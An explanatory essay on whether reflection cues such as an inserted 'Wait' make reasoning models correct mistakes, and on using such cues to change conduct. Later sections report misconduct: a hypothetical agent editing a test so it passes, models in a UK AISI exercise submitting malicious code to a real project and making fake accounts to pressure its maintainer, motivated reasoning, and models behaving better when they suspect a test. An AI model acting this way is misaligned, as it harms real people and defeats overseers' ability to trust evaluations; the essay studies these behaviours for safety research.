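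The students thought aloud, so the researchers could see what each one did when the window opened. Eleven mostly used the prompt to review what they were already doing. One of them considered the item about checking her progress towards her goal, said "Yeah, I actually did that already" and ticked the box. Twelve mostly treated the prompt as an instruction and dropped what they were doing to start one of the listed activities. The other five didn't clearly fit either pattern.

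Three weeks later, in a session on a different topic without prompts, the first group did much better on transfer questions than the second, even though their ticks alone might have suggested they were just going through the motions. The evidence is weak, because there were only 23 students and the researchers devised the categories after seeing how the students behaved. But it shows that a check isn't necessarily superficial just because it changes nothing.

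A reasoning trace is the closest thing a model has to a think-aloud protocol, and like one, it may not match the reasoning that actually produced the answer. But with a model, researchers can also give it the same problem hundreds of times, stop it midway and ask for an answer, or examine its activations.

### How often a second look changes the answer

The simplest test is whether the answer changes. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that gave a possible final answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of its marks. The researchers counted the text between each possible answer and the next as a reflection.

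More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Long and colleagues also found that most rechecks confirm the earlier result.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether training on successful corrections makes a model better at correcting itself. They built five training sets from the same 6,000 problems. In one, every trace included a correction. In another, every trace only confirmed answers that were already right. The other three mixed the two kinds. The two models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time, whichever set they were trained on. Engineers training a model to check without a cue may therefore gain little by selecting traces in which a check found a mistake.

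*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines individual reasoning steps instead of final answers. It defines a self-affirmation reflection as a redundant step that affirms what the model has already written, usually after correct reasoning. In the main example, a model is asked about arranging three mathematics books and five English books on a shelf so that each subject stays together. It calculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and adds, "Yes, that's correct."

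The multiplication is correct, but the answer is wrong because the two blocks of books can stand in only two orders, which gives 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440 arrangements. The example breaks off there, so the model may have fixed this later. But it had affirmed the arithmetic without catching the mistake in the set-up, as a model would if someone told it to check the multiplication in the jacket problem.

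To find such steps in bulk, the researchers had a larger model classify the steps in 500 solutions. It was right on 80.6% of a sample they had labelled by hand. The first word of a self-affirmation reflection tended to be less probable than that of other reflections, as if the model could as easily have continued the solution. The researchers therefore blocked "wait" only where its probability was low. This shortened the output of five models by 8% to 19% and left accuracy nearly unchanged, much like the complete ban in NoWait.

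An inserted "Wait" may be more likely to produce mere affirmation than one the model writes itself. It often goes where the model was unlikely to write the word, and in these models the unlikely "Waits" were more often mere affirmations. This is only an inference, because affirming and revising "Waits" overlapped in likelihood, and Liu, Shen and colleagues removed words instead of adding them.

### Reflections that make things worse

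The term "superficial self-reflection" comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They use it for reflections that don't lead to a better solution. In the output of a 7-billion-parameter model that had not yet had reinforcement learning, they found four patterns:

- confirming a right answer
- correcting a wrong one
- introducing an error into a right one
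- reflecting repeatedly without reaching a valid answer

They class only the last two as superficial, so a check that confirms a right answer doesn't count against the model.

In a smaller model, most phrases that signal reflection, such as "recheck", appeared in responses that ended in a wrong answer. We can't conclude much about reflection from this alone, because if a model gets 60% of problems wrong and reflects equally often on all of them, 60% of its reflections will be in wrong responses.

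The group's follow-up paper, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), makes a better comparison because it holds the question fixed. The researchers sampled 100 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero to each question and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate, which is roughly what we would expect if reflection made no difference. But whether the model reflected depended on what it had already written. It may have reflected more often after a bad start, which would hide some of the benefit.

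d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro set a stricter standard for real insight. A problem counts only if the model consistently failed it at earlier stages of training, seldom changed its approach at those stages, and now gets it right more often when it changes approach than it does overall. Such cases were vanishingly rare.

These studies also depend on recognising reflections, which is difficult. Liu, Chen and colleagues left "wait" off their list of phrases because it produced too many false positives. Even "check again" did not always indicate reflection. One response was looking for a multiple of 23 by trying successive numbers, and it planned to increase the number "and check again" each time, which meant testing a new number rather than reconsidering earlier work. Using GPT-4o-mini as a judge led to different mistakes, so they counted a reflection only when both the phrase list and the judge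 identified one.

### Why confirming a right answer isn't idle

A critic of these findings could say that a check that confirms an answer is still useful if it could have rejected it. The share of checks that confirm an answer depends mostly on how often the model is right. If a model is right 95% of the time, even a perfect check would confirm 95% of its answers.

What matters is whether wrong answers pass as easily as right ones:

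odds of being right after a check passes = odds before × (share of right answers that pass ÷ share of wrong answers that pass)

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its check passes 98% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The check then passes 88% of all answers, and an answer that passes has an 89% chance of being right. If the check passed every answer, that chance would be 80%. Both checks would look overwhelmingly confirmatory in a count like Kang and colleagues', but only the first catches any wrong answers.

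Their own early-stopping experiment supports this reply. A small detector monitored Qwen3-8B's trace and ended the reasoning at the first possible answer. The table gives the resulting error rates, and its last column shows the net reduction in errors when the model could continue.

| Problems | Errors after stopping early | Errors after continuing | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 competition | 22.1% | 17.9% | 19% |
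| 2025 competition | 35.0% | 29.2% | 17% |
| AMC competition | 10.0% | 7.0% | 30% |
| 500 mixed competition problems | 5.6% | 2.6% | 54% |
| Olympiad problems | 23.1% | 19.8% | 14% |
| Average | 19.1% | 15.3% | 20% |

Letting the model continue after it seemed to have reached an answer raised average accuracy by only 3.8 points, but it removed about a fifth of the errors. Stopping early saved 30% of the tokens, but on the easiest set it more than doubled the error rate. Some of the extra errors probably came from the detector, which may have stopped the model before it had reached an answer. Even so, the results are hard to explain if the later checks never correct anything.

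They don't show that an extra check prompted by an engineer would remove another fifth of the errors, because the model's own checks have already failed to remove the ones that remain.

### Whether the answer was already settled

A check is more likely to matter if the model hasn't yet settled on an answer. In the traces that Hwang and colleagues followed, the model usually settled when the answer's probability jumped. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall".

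They used this distinction to compare two 32-billion-parameter models built on the same pretrained model. DeepSeek's model had learned from about 800,000 examples, and s1.1 from about 1,000 traces written by DeepSeek-R1. On problems they got right, s1.1 wrote about 1.5 times as many "rethink" waits as DeepSeek's model. But a "rethink" in DeepSeek's model was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the right answer. Training on 1,000 traces seems to have taught s1.1 where the word tends to go, but not how to follow it with equally useful reasoning.

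Of these results, this one is the most like the case of a student who has learned what a reflection should sound like. The comparison is only correlational, and a stronger model may find the answer soon after a "wait" for other reasons. Hwang and colleagues also blocked words typical of wrong traces, including "wait" and "alternatively". Average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% in DeepSeek's model and rose from 70.2% to 71.2% in s1.1. That fits the same explanation, although the blocked words also included common ones such as "if" and "in".

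In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through a trace. They also asked a second language model whether the unfinished text indicated an answer yet. If the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can, the first model is writing as though it were still deciding when the outcome is already largely fixed. The researchers call this performative reasoning.

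How performative the reasoning was depended heavily on the question. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could usually predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from the start, while the reader caught up only later. On doctoral-level science questions, the two improved together. The average difference between their rates of improvement, where zero means they improved in step, was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning remained partly performative even on hard questions.

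In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave the eventual answer a probability of more than 90% from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another trace, about the output of a line of Python code, the probe at first favoured the answer for Python 2. The model then wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

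Reconsiderations were more common when the answer wasn't settled. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 general-knowledge traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. In these traces, about one step in 67 was a reconsideration, compared with one in 30 in the rest. Boppana and colleagues conclude that reconsiderations, when they appear, are genuine.

That conclusion is too strong. A trace counts as confident only if the probe's confidence never dropped, so any reconsideration that substantially lowered confidence in the answer puts its trace in the other group. Some difference between the groups therefore follows from the definition. The confident traces also contained reconsiderations, at almost half the rate of the others.

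The timing of individual reconsiderations is also inconclusive. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to general-knowledge questions, they were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction. That pattern disappeared on the science questions, and in GPT-OSS the reconsiderations tended to come before the shift. The results also changed with the length of the window. So nobody can yet tell from the activations whether a particular "wait" caused a change of mind, reflected one or did neither.

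### The alarm test

A more direct approach is to test whether a model reacts differently to right and wrong steps, as Kou and colleagues did with an alarm test. For each problem, they took a series of correct steps and made a copy with one arithmetic error. In the jacket problem, 25% of 80 might be 20 in one version and 25 in the other. The model continued both versions, and simple software recorded whether a word such as "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

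The test gives two rates. The hit rate is the share of faulty versions after which the word appears, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct versions after which it appears. Neither is enough by itself, since a model that wrote "wait" after every sentence would have a perfect hit rate. Kou and colleagues therefore combined them in two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals:

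d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives z = 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. The first measure, d′, shows how well the word separates faulty steps from correct ones. It is zero whenever the word is equally common after both. The second, c, is high when the model seldom writes the word and negative when it writes it often.

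For OLMo-3 before reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 47.1% of the faulty versions and 19.9% of the correct ones:

d′ = −0.073 − (−0.845) = 0.77

c = −½ × (−0.073 − 0.845) = 0.46

After reinforcement learning, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%:

d′ = 0.634 − (−0.662) = 1.30

c = −½ × (0.634 − 0.662) = 0.01

As "wait" became more frequent, it also became a better detector of errors. Kou and colleagues had predicted that it would lose its connection with errors as it became more common. For all words of this kind, not just "wait", d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09. The result for "wait" counts against the strongest version of prediction 4, in which a model writes the word purely out of habit.

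Even so, a "wait" is poor evidence of a mistake, because most steps are right. If a share e of steps contain an error,

chance that a "wait" marks an error = e × hit rate ÷ [e × hit rate + (1 − e) × false-alarm rate]

If one step in ten is faulty, about 21% of "waits" would follow a faulty step before reinforcement learning (0.0471 ÷ [0.0471 + 0.1791]) and about 24% afterwards (0.0737 ÷ [0.0737 + 0.2286]). Roughly three out of four would still follow a correct step. The improvement is clearer in the steps that no "wait" follows. By the same arithmetic, 6.8% of those would contain an error before reinforcement learning and 3.8% afterwards.

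The test covers only planted arithmetic errors, which models handle differently from their own. The reinforcement-learning result comes from a single training run. When OLMo-3 instead learned from reasoning traces first, reinforcement learning changed the alarm very little. A model can also write "wait" after a mistake without fixing it.

An inserted cue also needs a different version of the test. If an engineer adds "Wait" after every step, the word carries no information about whether a step is right. She has to score what the model does next, counting a change to a faulty step as a hit and a change to a correct step as a false alarm.

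Suppose a model changes 40% of faulty steps and 10% of correct ones without a cue, and 60% and 25% with it. The model changes half again as many faulty steps with the cue because it is more willing to change any step (c falls from 0.77 to 0.21). It is no better at telling which steps need changing (d′ falls slightly, from 1.03 to 0.93). If one step in ten is faulty, the cue would lead to 2 more changes to faulty steps per hundred steps and 13.5 more changes to correct ones.

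### When another model does the judging

Software can detect the word "wait", but deciding whether a sentence really revises something takes judgement. Researchers often leave this to another language model because human labelling is slow and expensive. Kou and colleagues tested whether the AI labels were reliable. Experts agreed on labels for 60 sentences that OLMo-3 had written before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had written each one. Two AI judges labelled the same sentences. The table gives the estimated share of sentences that contained a revision.

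| Who judged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| First AI judge | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second AI judge | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The experts found that revision became much more common, but a researcher who relied on the first judge would have reported that it became half as common.

The first judge's agreement with the experts was 0.64, where 1 is perfect, not far below the second judge's 0.71. But an overall agreement score doesn't show where the mistakes fall. The first judge was fairly accurate on the later version but greatly overcounted revisions in the earlier one, which reversed the trend. Mistakes spread evenly over both versions would only have made the trend less clear.

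Sixty sentences is a small sample, and the experts settled their labels through discussion, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed independently. The risk is still serious for anyone testing a cue, because a cue changes the style of the text. A judge that counts "let me double-check" as a revision will find more revisions with the cue even if the model never changes a number.

### A procedure for judging a cue

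An engineer can put these methods together without access to a model's activations, provided that she can edit its text.

1. Run the planted-mistake test described earlier on about 200 pairs of correct and faulty partial solutions, with the cue and with a neutral word.
2. Ignore what the model writes about checking. Record whether it replaces the step and uses the new value afterwards. If it writes "Wait, the tax applies to the reduced price" and then still answers $68, count that as no revision.
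3. Compute d′ and c for the cue and for the neutral word. If only c has changed, the cue makes the model revise more but not more accurately. With 200 pairs, a difference in d′ of less than about 0.4 could easily be due to chance.
4. If an AI judge does any of the scoring, label at least 50 outputs from each condition by hand, without knowing which condition they came from. Compare the judge's error rates in the two conditions, not just its overall agreement.
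5. Measure the correction and corruption rates on the model's own complete solutions, since results on planted mistakes may not carry over.

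## Using cues to change conduct instead of answers

An engineer might also want a model to reconsider its conduct, for example when it deceives or flatters a user or cheats on a task. Suppose an agent must fix the shop's pricing program, which charges $68 for the jacket and so fails a test that expects $66. The agent could correct the formula or edit the test to expect $68. If it edits the test and the software then adds "Wait, check that", the agent may rerun the test, see that it passes and finish. Checking the result doesn't help, because the problem is how the agent got it.

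In this case a person could at least compare the test before and after. Often there is nothing like an answer key, and two reasonable people may disagree about whether praise for a business plan was kind or flattering. The counterpart of the correction rate is the share of bad actions that a cue stops, and the counterpart of the corruption rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. Both depend on whose judgement counts. The second rate matters because a cue that made an agent refuse every task would stop every bad action too.

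A cue about conduct may also signal to the model that it is being tested. "Could this harm anyone?" is an unusual question in the middle of a programming task, whereas "Check your last step" is ordinary in an arithmetic problem. A model trained on text about safety tests may treat the unusual question as a sign of one, and may then behave well only when the context suggests it is being observed.

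### The hopeful case and the objections to it

*Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems act as intended, argues that better metacognition could improve a model's conduct. Just as people often stop themselves when they feel an urge to shout at someone, a model might notice, before tampering with a test, that doing so goes against most of its training. This could make the model act more consistently on the values it has, though it wouldn't give the model good values.

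The post draws on a study that compared people thinking aloud with reasoning traces from 18 models. The models had useful reasoning habits but often didn't use them unprompted, which is called a production deficiency. But when the researchers prompted models to use the kind of reasoning that had helped most on a task, performance fell almost as often as it rose. The post also concedes that better metacognition would help a model with bad goals pursue them more competently.

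One reader objected that training on conversations with people often rewards "slop", meaning fluent but mistaken work, so better metacognition might reduce slop in programming but only slightly in conversation. The post's author accepted that this cause would remain, but replied that models doing people's jobs will need right answers more than pleasing ones. Another reader pointed out that detectors of wrong answers often work poorly outside the topics they were trained on, in which case skill at noticing arithmetic errors may not carry over to noticing bad conduct. More hopefully, a reader noted that reasoning models had become more accurate at deciding which requests to refuse, since a model sometimes has to work out what is right before it can do it.

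A reflection cue might be enough to correct misconduct that is only a lapse. But if the misconduct comes from training that rewarded the model for finishing tasks or pleasing users, the model may use the extra reasoning the cue prompts to justify what it was already going to do.

### From requests for fairness to a trained token

In the oldest experiments on this question, researchers asked models to avoid bias. In 2023, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic took questions that invite stereotypes and added a request to make sure the answer was unbiased. The request made answers less biased in models with at least about 22 billion parameters, and the effect generally grew with model size. In a test about admitting students to a law course, the largest model could overcorrect and favour Black students. Whether that is an error depends on what counts as fair, so the experiment had no agreed corruption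 rate.

In the 2024 paper *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Guangliang Liu and colleagues examined what such requests change inside a model. They concluded that the requests help the model find a shortcut to a more acceptable answer without much reducing the bias in its internal activations. They called this kind of correction superficial, though it differs somewhat from the superficial compliance described earlier because the answer does improve. That may be enough for an engineer who only needs a fairer answer to one question. It is more worrying if she expects the model to behave fairly in situations that the request doesn't mention.

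A newer method trains reasoning models to interrupt themselves when they begin to write something harmful. In *Self-Reflection Improves Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) added a special token that marks the start of a reflection and trained models to use it to recover. The models' score on HCR, a safety measure where lower is better, fell from 13.8% to 4.1%. The models also became more helpful, so the improvement can't have come simply from refusing more. They were also safer under several kinds of attack that the training didn't target.

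This is good evidence that a model can change course partway through a harmful answer. But the training taught the models both when to stop and what to do next, so the result doesn't show that an inserted "Wait" would have the same effect on a model without that training.

### When a model's judgement and its actions differ

A security incident provides the best evidence that models can judge an act correctly and still carry it out. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world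 harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the situation without internet access. When an agent's history grows too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

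After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

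This looks like a production deficiency in conduct, but nobody knows whether asking the question during the task would have stopped the attack. The researchers asked it in one copy of the situation and continued the task in another, so no model had to answer and then carry on.

Some models raised the problem themselves and attacked anyway. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 wrote "Hmm, wait. Let me reconsider", weighed the risk to real people, looked for more evidence and eventually stated that the maintainer was simulated. These percentages don't measure how well such reflection works, because they leave out any runs in which it prevented an attack.

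The reasons models gave are more discouraging. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that favours completing tasks, though they had little direct evidence of this. A cue such as "Is this person real?" could prompt another bad argument of the same kind. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, which is a reason to cue early.

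The researchers also added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 then attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is alarming given an explicit prohibition but far below the rate with the 16 facts alone. Telling the model what to do had a much larger effect than giving it reasons to reach the same conclusion. Unlike a metacognitive prompt, a prohibition supplies the conclusion, and an engineer can write one only if she foresees the act. Still, the pattern resembles the gain that Hübner's students got from the question about remedies. Asking "Who could this harm, and what will you change?" might therefore work better than asking only "Who could this harm?"

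### Whether the cue gives away a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, but in only 2% did its reasoning mention that the exercise might be an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended). When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test in 45% of its answers. Asking about purpose suggests a test more directly than asking about harm would, but the result shows that the model could often recognise the test when prompted to think about it.

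A cue could appear to work for this reason alone. Suppose it raises the share of runs in which a model suspects a test from 2% to 45% and does nothing else. If the model never attacks when it suspects a test and attacks in 60% of the other runs, then

attack rate = (1 − share of runs with suspicion) × 60%

The rate falls from about 59% to 33%. This would look like a large improvement to an engineer, but the cue hasn't changed how the model acts when it believes the task is real.

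The newer Anthropic models in these exercises present the same difficulty. They attacked much less than Mythos 5 but suspected an alignment test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't attribute the lower attack rate to better conduct. Suspecting that the targets are fake is different from suspecting an alignment test, and it may even make an attack seem harmless. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, yet it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%.

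An engineer can reduce the problem by using the cue in ordinary work as well as in tests. By the usual rule for updating on evidence,

odds of a test after the cue = odds before × (share of tests with the cue ÷ share of real tasks with the cue)

If the cue appears in half of all tests and 1% of real tasks, seeing it multiplies the odds that the model is being tested by 50. A cue that appears equally often in both doesn't help the model tell them apart. This assumes the model could learn where the cue appears, for example in training. Even a cue it has never seen may resemble safety tests it has read about, so plain wording such as "Who else does this affect?" is probably safer than wording about ethics.

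### Reviewers and a safety lead in teams of agents

Another way to make a model reconsider is to have other agents check its work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this on tasks where safety conflicted with a business goal. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000.

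Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so treating every case would have exceeded it. Since there was no single correct answer, the researchers used the balance a single agent struck between safety and cost as their standard. A higher safety score isn't always better, because a program that treated everyone would catch every case but cost four times the budget.

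A team of one manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model, usually caught fewer cases than a single agent. The difference was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about one for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some teams, the researchers required reviewers to approve each piece of work, and they asked some of these reviewers to consider whether the whole system was still safe. In others, they made every programmer personally responsible for the system's safety, with orders to fix any problem, whoever had caused it. Neither approach reliably closed the gap.

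Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, although results were uneven for two of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document from the manager setting out the safety requirements. The table gives the average gain in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team. The last column shows how much of that gain remained after adjusting statistically for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

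| Arrangement | Gain in points | Gain left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears after the adjustment. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that agents in teams show diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. These agents tested the whole program less often and were less likely to fix the problems they found. The safety document seems to have worked differently, by making each programmer more cautious.

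This explanation is less certain than the table may suggest. Another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour, and adjusting for that behaviour can't prove that it caused the difference. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the same three behaviours explained much less of the gap. All the agents were Claude models.

The result still matters for where to send a cue. An agent responsible for one part of a program may notice a danger in the whole but lack the authority to remove it, much like the students who found gaps but had no text to reread. Authority alone wasn't enough, since the programmers who all had orders to fix safety problems did no better. An engineer running a team of agents should probably send the cue to one agent whose job is to act on it, instead of reminding all of them.

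### Standing rules that failed unnoticed

Companies usually try to control a model's manner with standing instructions in the system prompt. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a paper by Nepal, Soh and colleagues submitted to a 2027 conference, examines whether an agent followed such instructions. The agent, built on the older model GPT-4o, guided people through a four-day programme of reflection on their careers. The researchers coded all 17,930 turns of its conversations with 185 participants, using language models whose labels they had checked against those of human coders.

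The agent followed rules that are easy to check, such as a limit on the length of its replies. It was also told to challenge people gently and not to flatter them, but it almost never challenged them and praised them in half of its turns. A reader of a single friendly reply would see nothing wrong, so these failures could occur in nearly every conversation without anyone noticing.

The agent broke the rules about manner under both system prompts in the trial. Because both prompts included the rules, the audit can't show whether the rules had a small effect or none. It also didn't test a cue that arrives during the conversation, which might work better than an instruction given at the start.

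The audit also gives reason to choose carefully which conduct to target. In the original trial, people who talked to the agent ended slightly more doubtful about their careers than people who answered similar questions in a written journal. Nepal and colleagues found no link between flattery and any outcome, but the participants whom the agent pressed most often to make a decision ended with the most doubt. This is only a correlation, and people who were already doubtful may have led the agent to press them more often. Still, a cue that stopped the agent's flattery might have improved its manner without helping anyone.

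Nepal and colleagues recommend rules that let someone check from the transcripts whether the model followed them. "Name one weakness in the plan before you praise it" is easier to check than "Don't flatter". But the model can satisfy it by naming a trivial weakness, so the engineer still has to read some of the replies.

### Reminders in long conversations

Anthropic uses the system prompt in the Claude apps to encourage certain behaviours and to give guidance on handling sensitive conversations with care. The prompt's influence may weaken as a conversation grows. A company can add a reminder later, which is a reflection cue if the company uses it to ask the model to reconsider its conduct.

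Claude users have described a "long conversation reminder" of this kind. Unverified copies they posted online contain instructions to skip flattery, avoid emojis unless the user wants them, and avoid encouraging self-destructive behaviour. The text mixes wellbeing concerns with style rules, so if conduct changed after it appeared, nobody could tell which part caused the change.

The public evidence about the reminder's effects consists mostly of complaints. An opinion piece in UX Magazine describes conversations that began as productive collaboration and turned critical and suspicious after the reminder appeared. One user reported that long conversations kept turning into discussions of the reminder. These accounts suggest that a cue meant to reduce flattery may make the model needlessly critical. They can't show how common this is, because people who noticed no change had little reason to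 write about it.

Conversation length is another possible cause. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude had been telling users to go to sleep. One person it interviewed suggested that the model might write phrases such as "good night" when its context window was nearly full, but said Anthropic would have to do research to find the real reason. If long conversations alone change a model's behaviour, comparing its replies before and after the reminder will give a misleading picture of the reminder's effect. A company could separate the two effects by adding the reminder to a random half of the conversations that reach a given length. No such comparison of the Claude reminder appears to be public.

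### What has been tested on conduct

None of the five predictions has had a direct test on conduct, although some of the evidence bears on them.

| Prediction | Closest evidence on conduct | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A cue works where a skill goes unused | Six models attacked although they judged the attack harmful when asked | Asking the question during the task and letting the model continue |
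| 2. Wording matters when it adds a step | A prohibition reduced attacks far more than added facts did | A question about harm, with and without a request to change the plan |
| 3. Strugglers gain more | Larger models responded more to requests for fairness, which points the other way | The same cue on models that misbehave at different rates |
| 4. Many will comply superficially | Requests for fairness improved answers more than internal activations | Whether a cue changes actions or only the reasoning before them |
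| 5. An unchanged cue wears off | Complaints about long conversations, which don't measure this | The same reminder repeated, with a control |

The first two tests could share one experiment, based on AISI's method of restarting a model from the same point. One copy would get no added text, a second would get "Continue", a third "Who could this harm?", and a fourth "Who could this harm, and what will you change?" All four would then continue the task, and researchers would score only their actions, not what they wrote about harm. About 100 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a fall in attacks from 60% to 40%.

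In half of the exercises, the maintainer should have agreed to the attack as part of the test. A good cue would not stop the model from carrying out these authorized attacks, but a cue that only made the model more cautious in general would. The researchers should also record how often each version led the model to suspect an alignment test, and repeat the experiment with the cue also placed in harmless tasks, so that its presence no longer signals a test.
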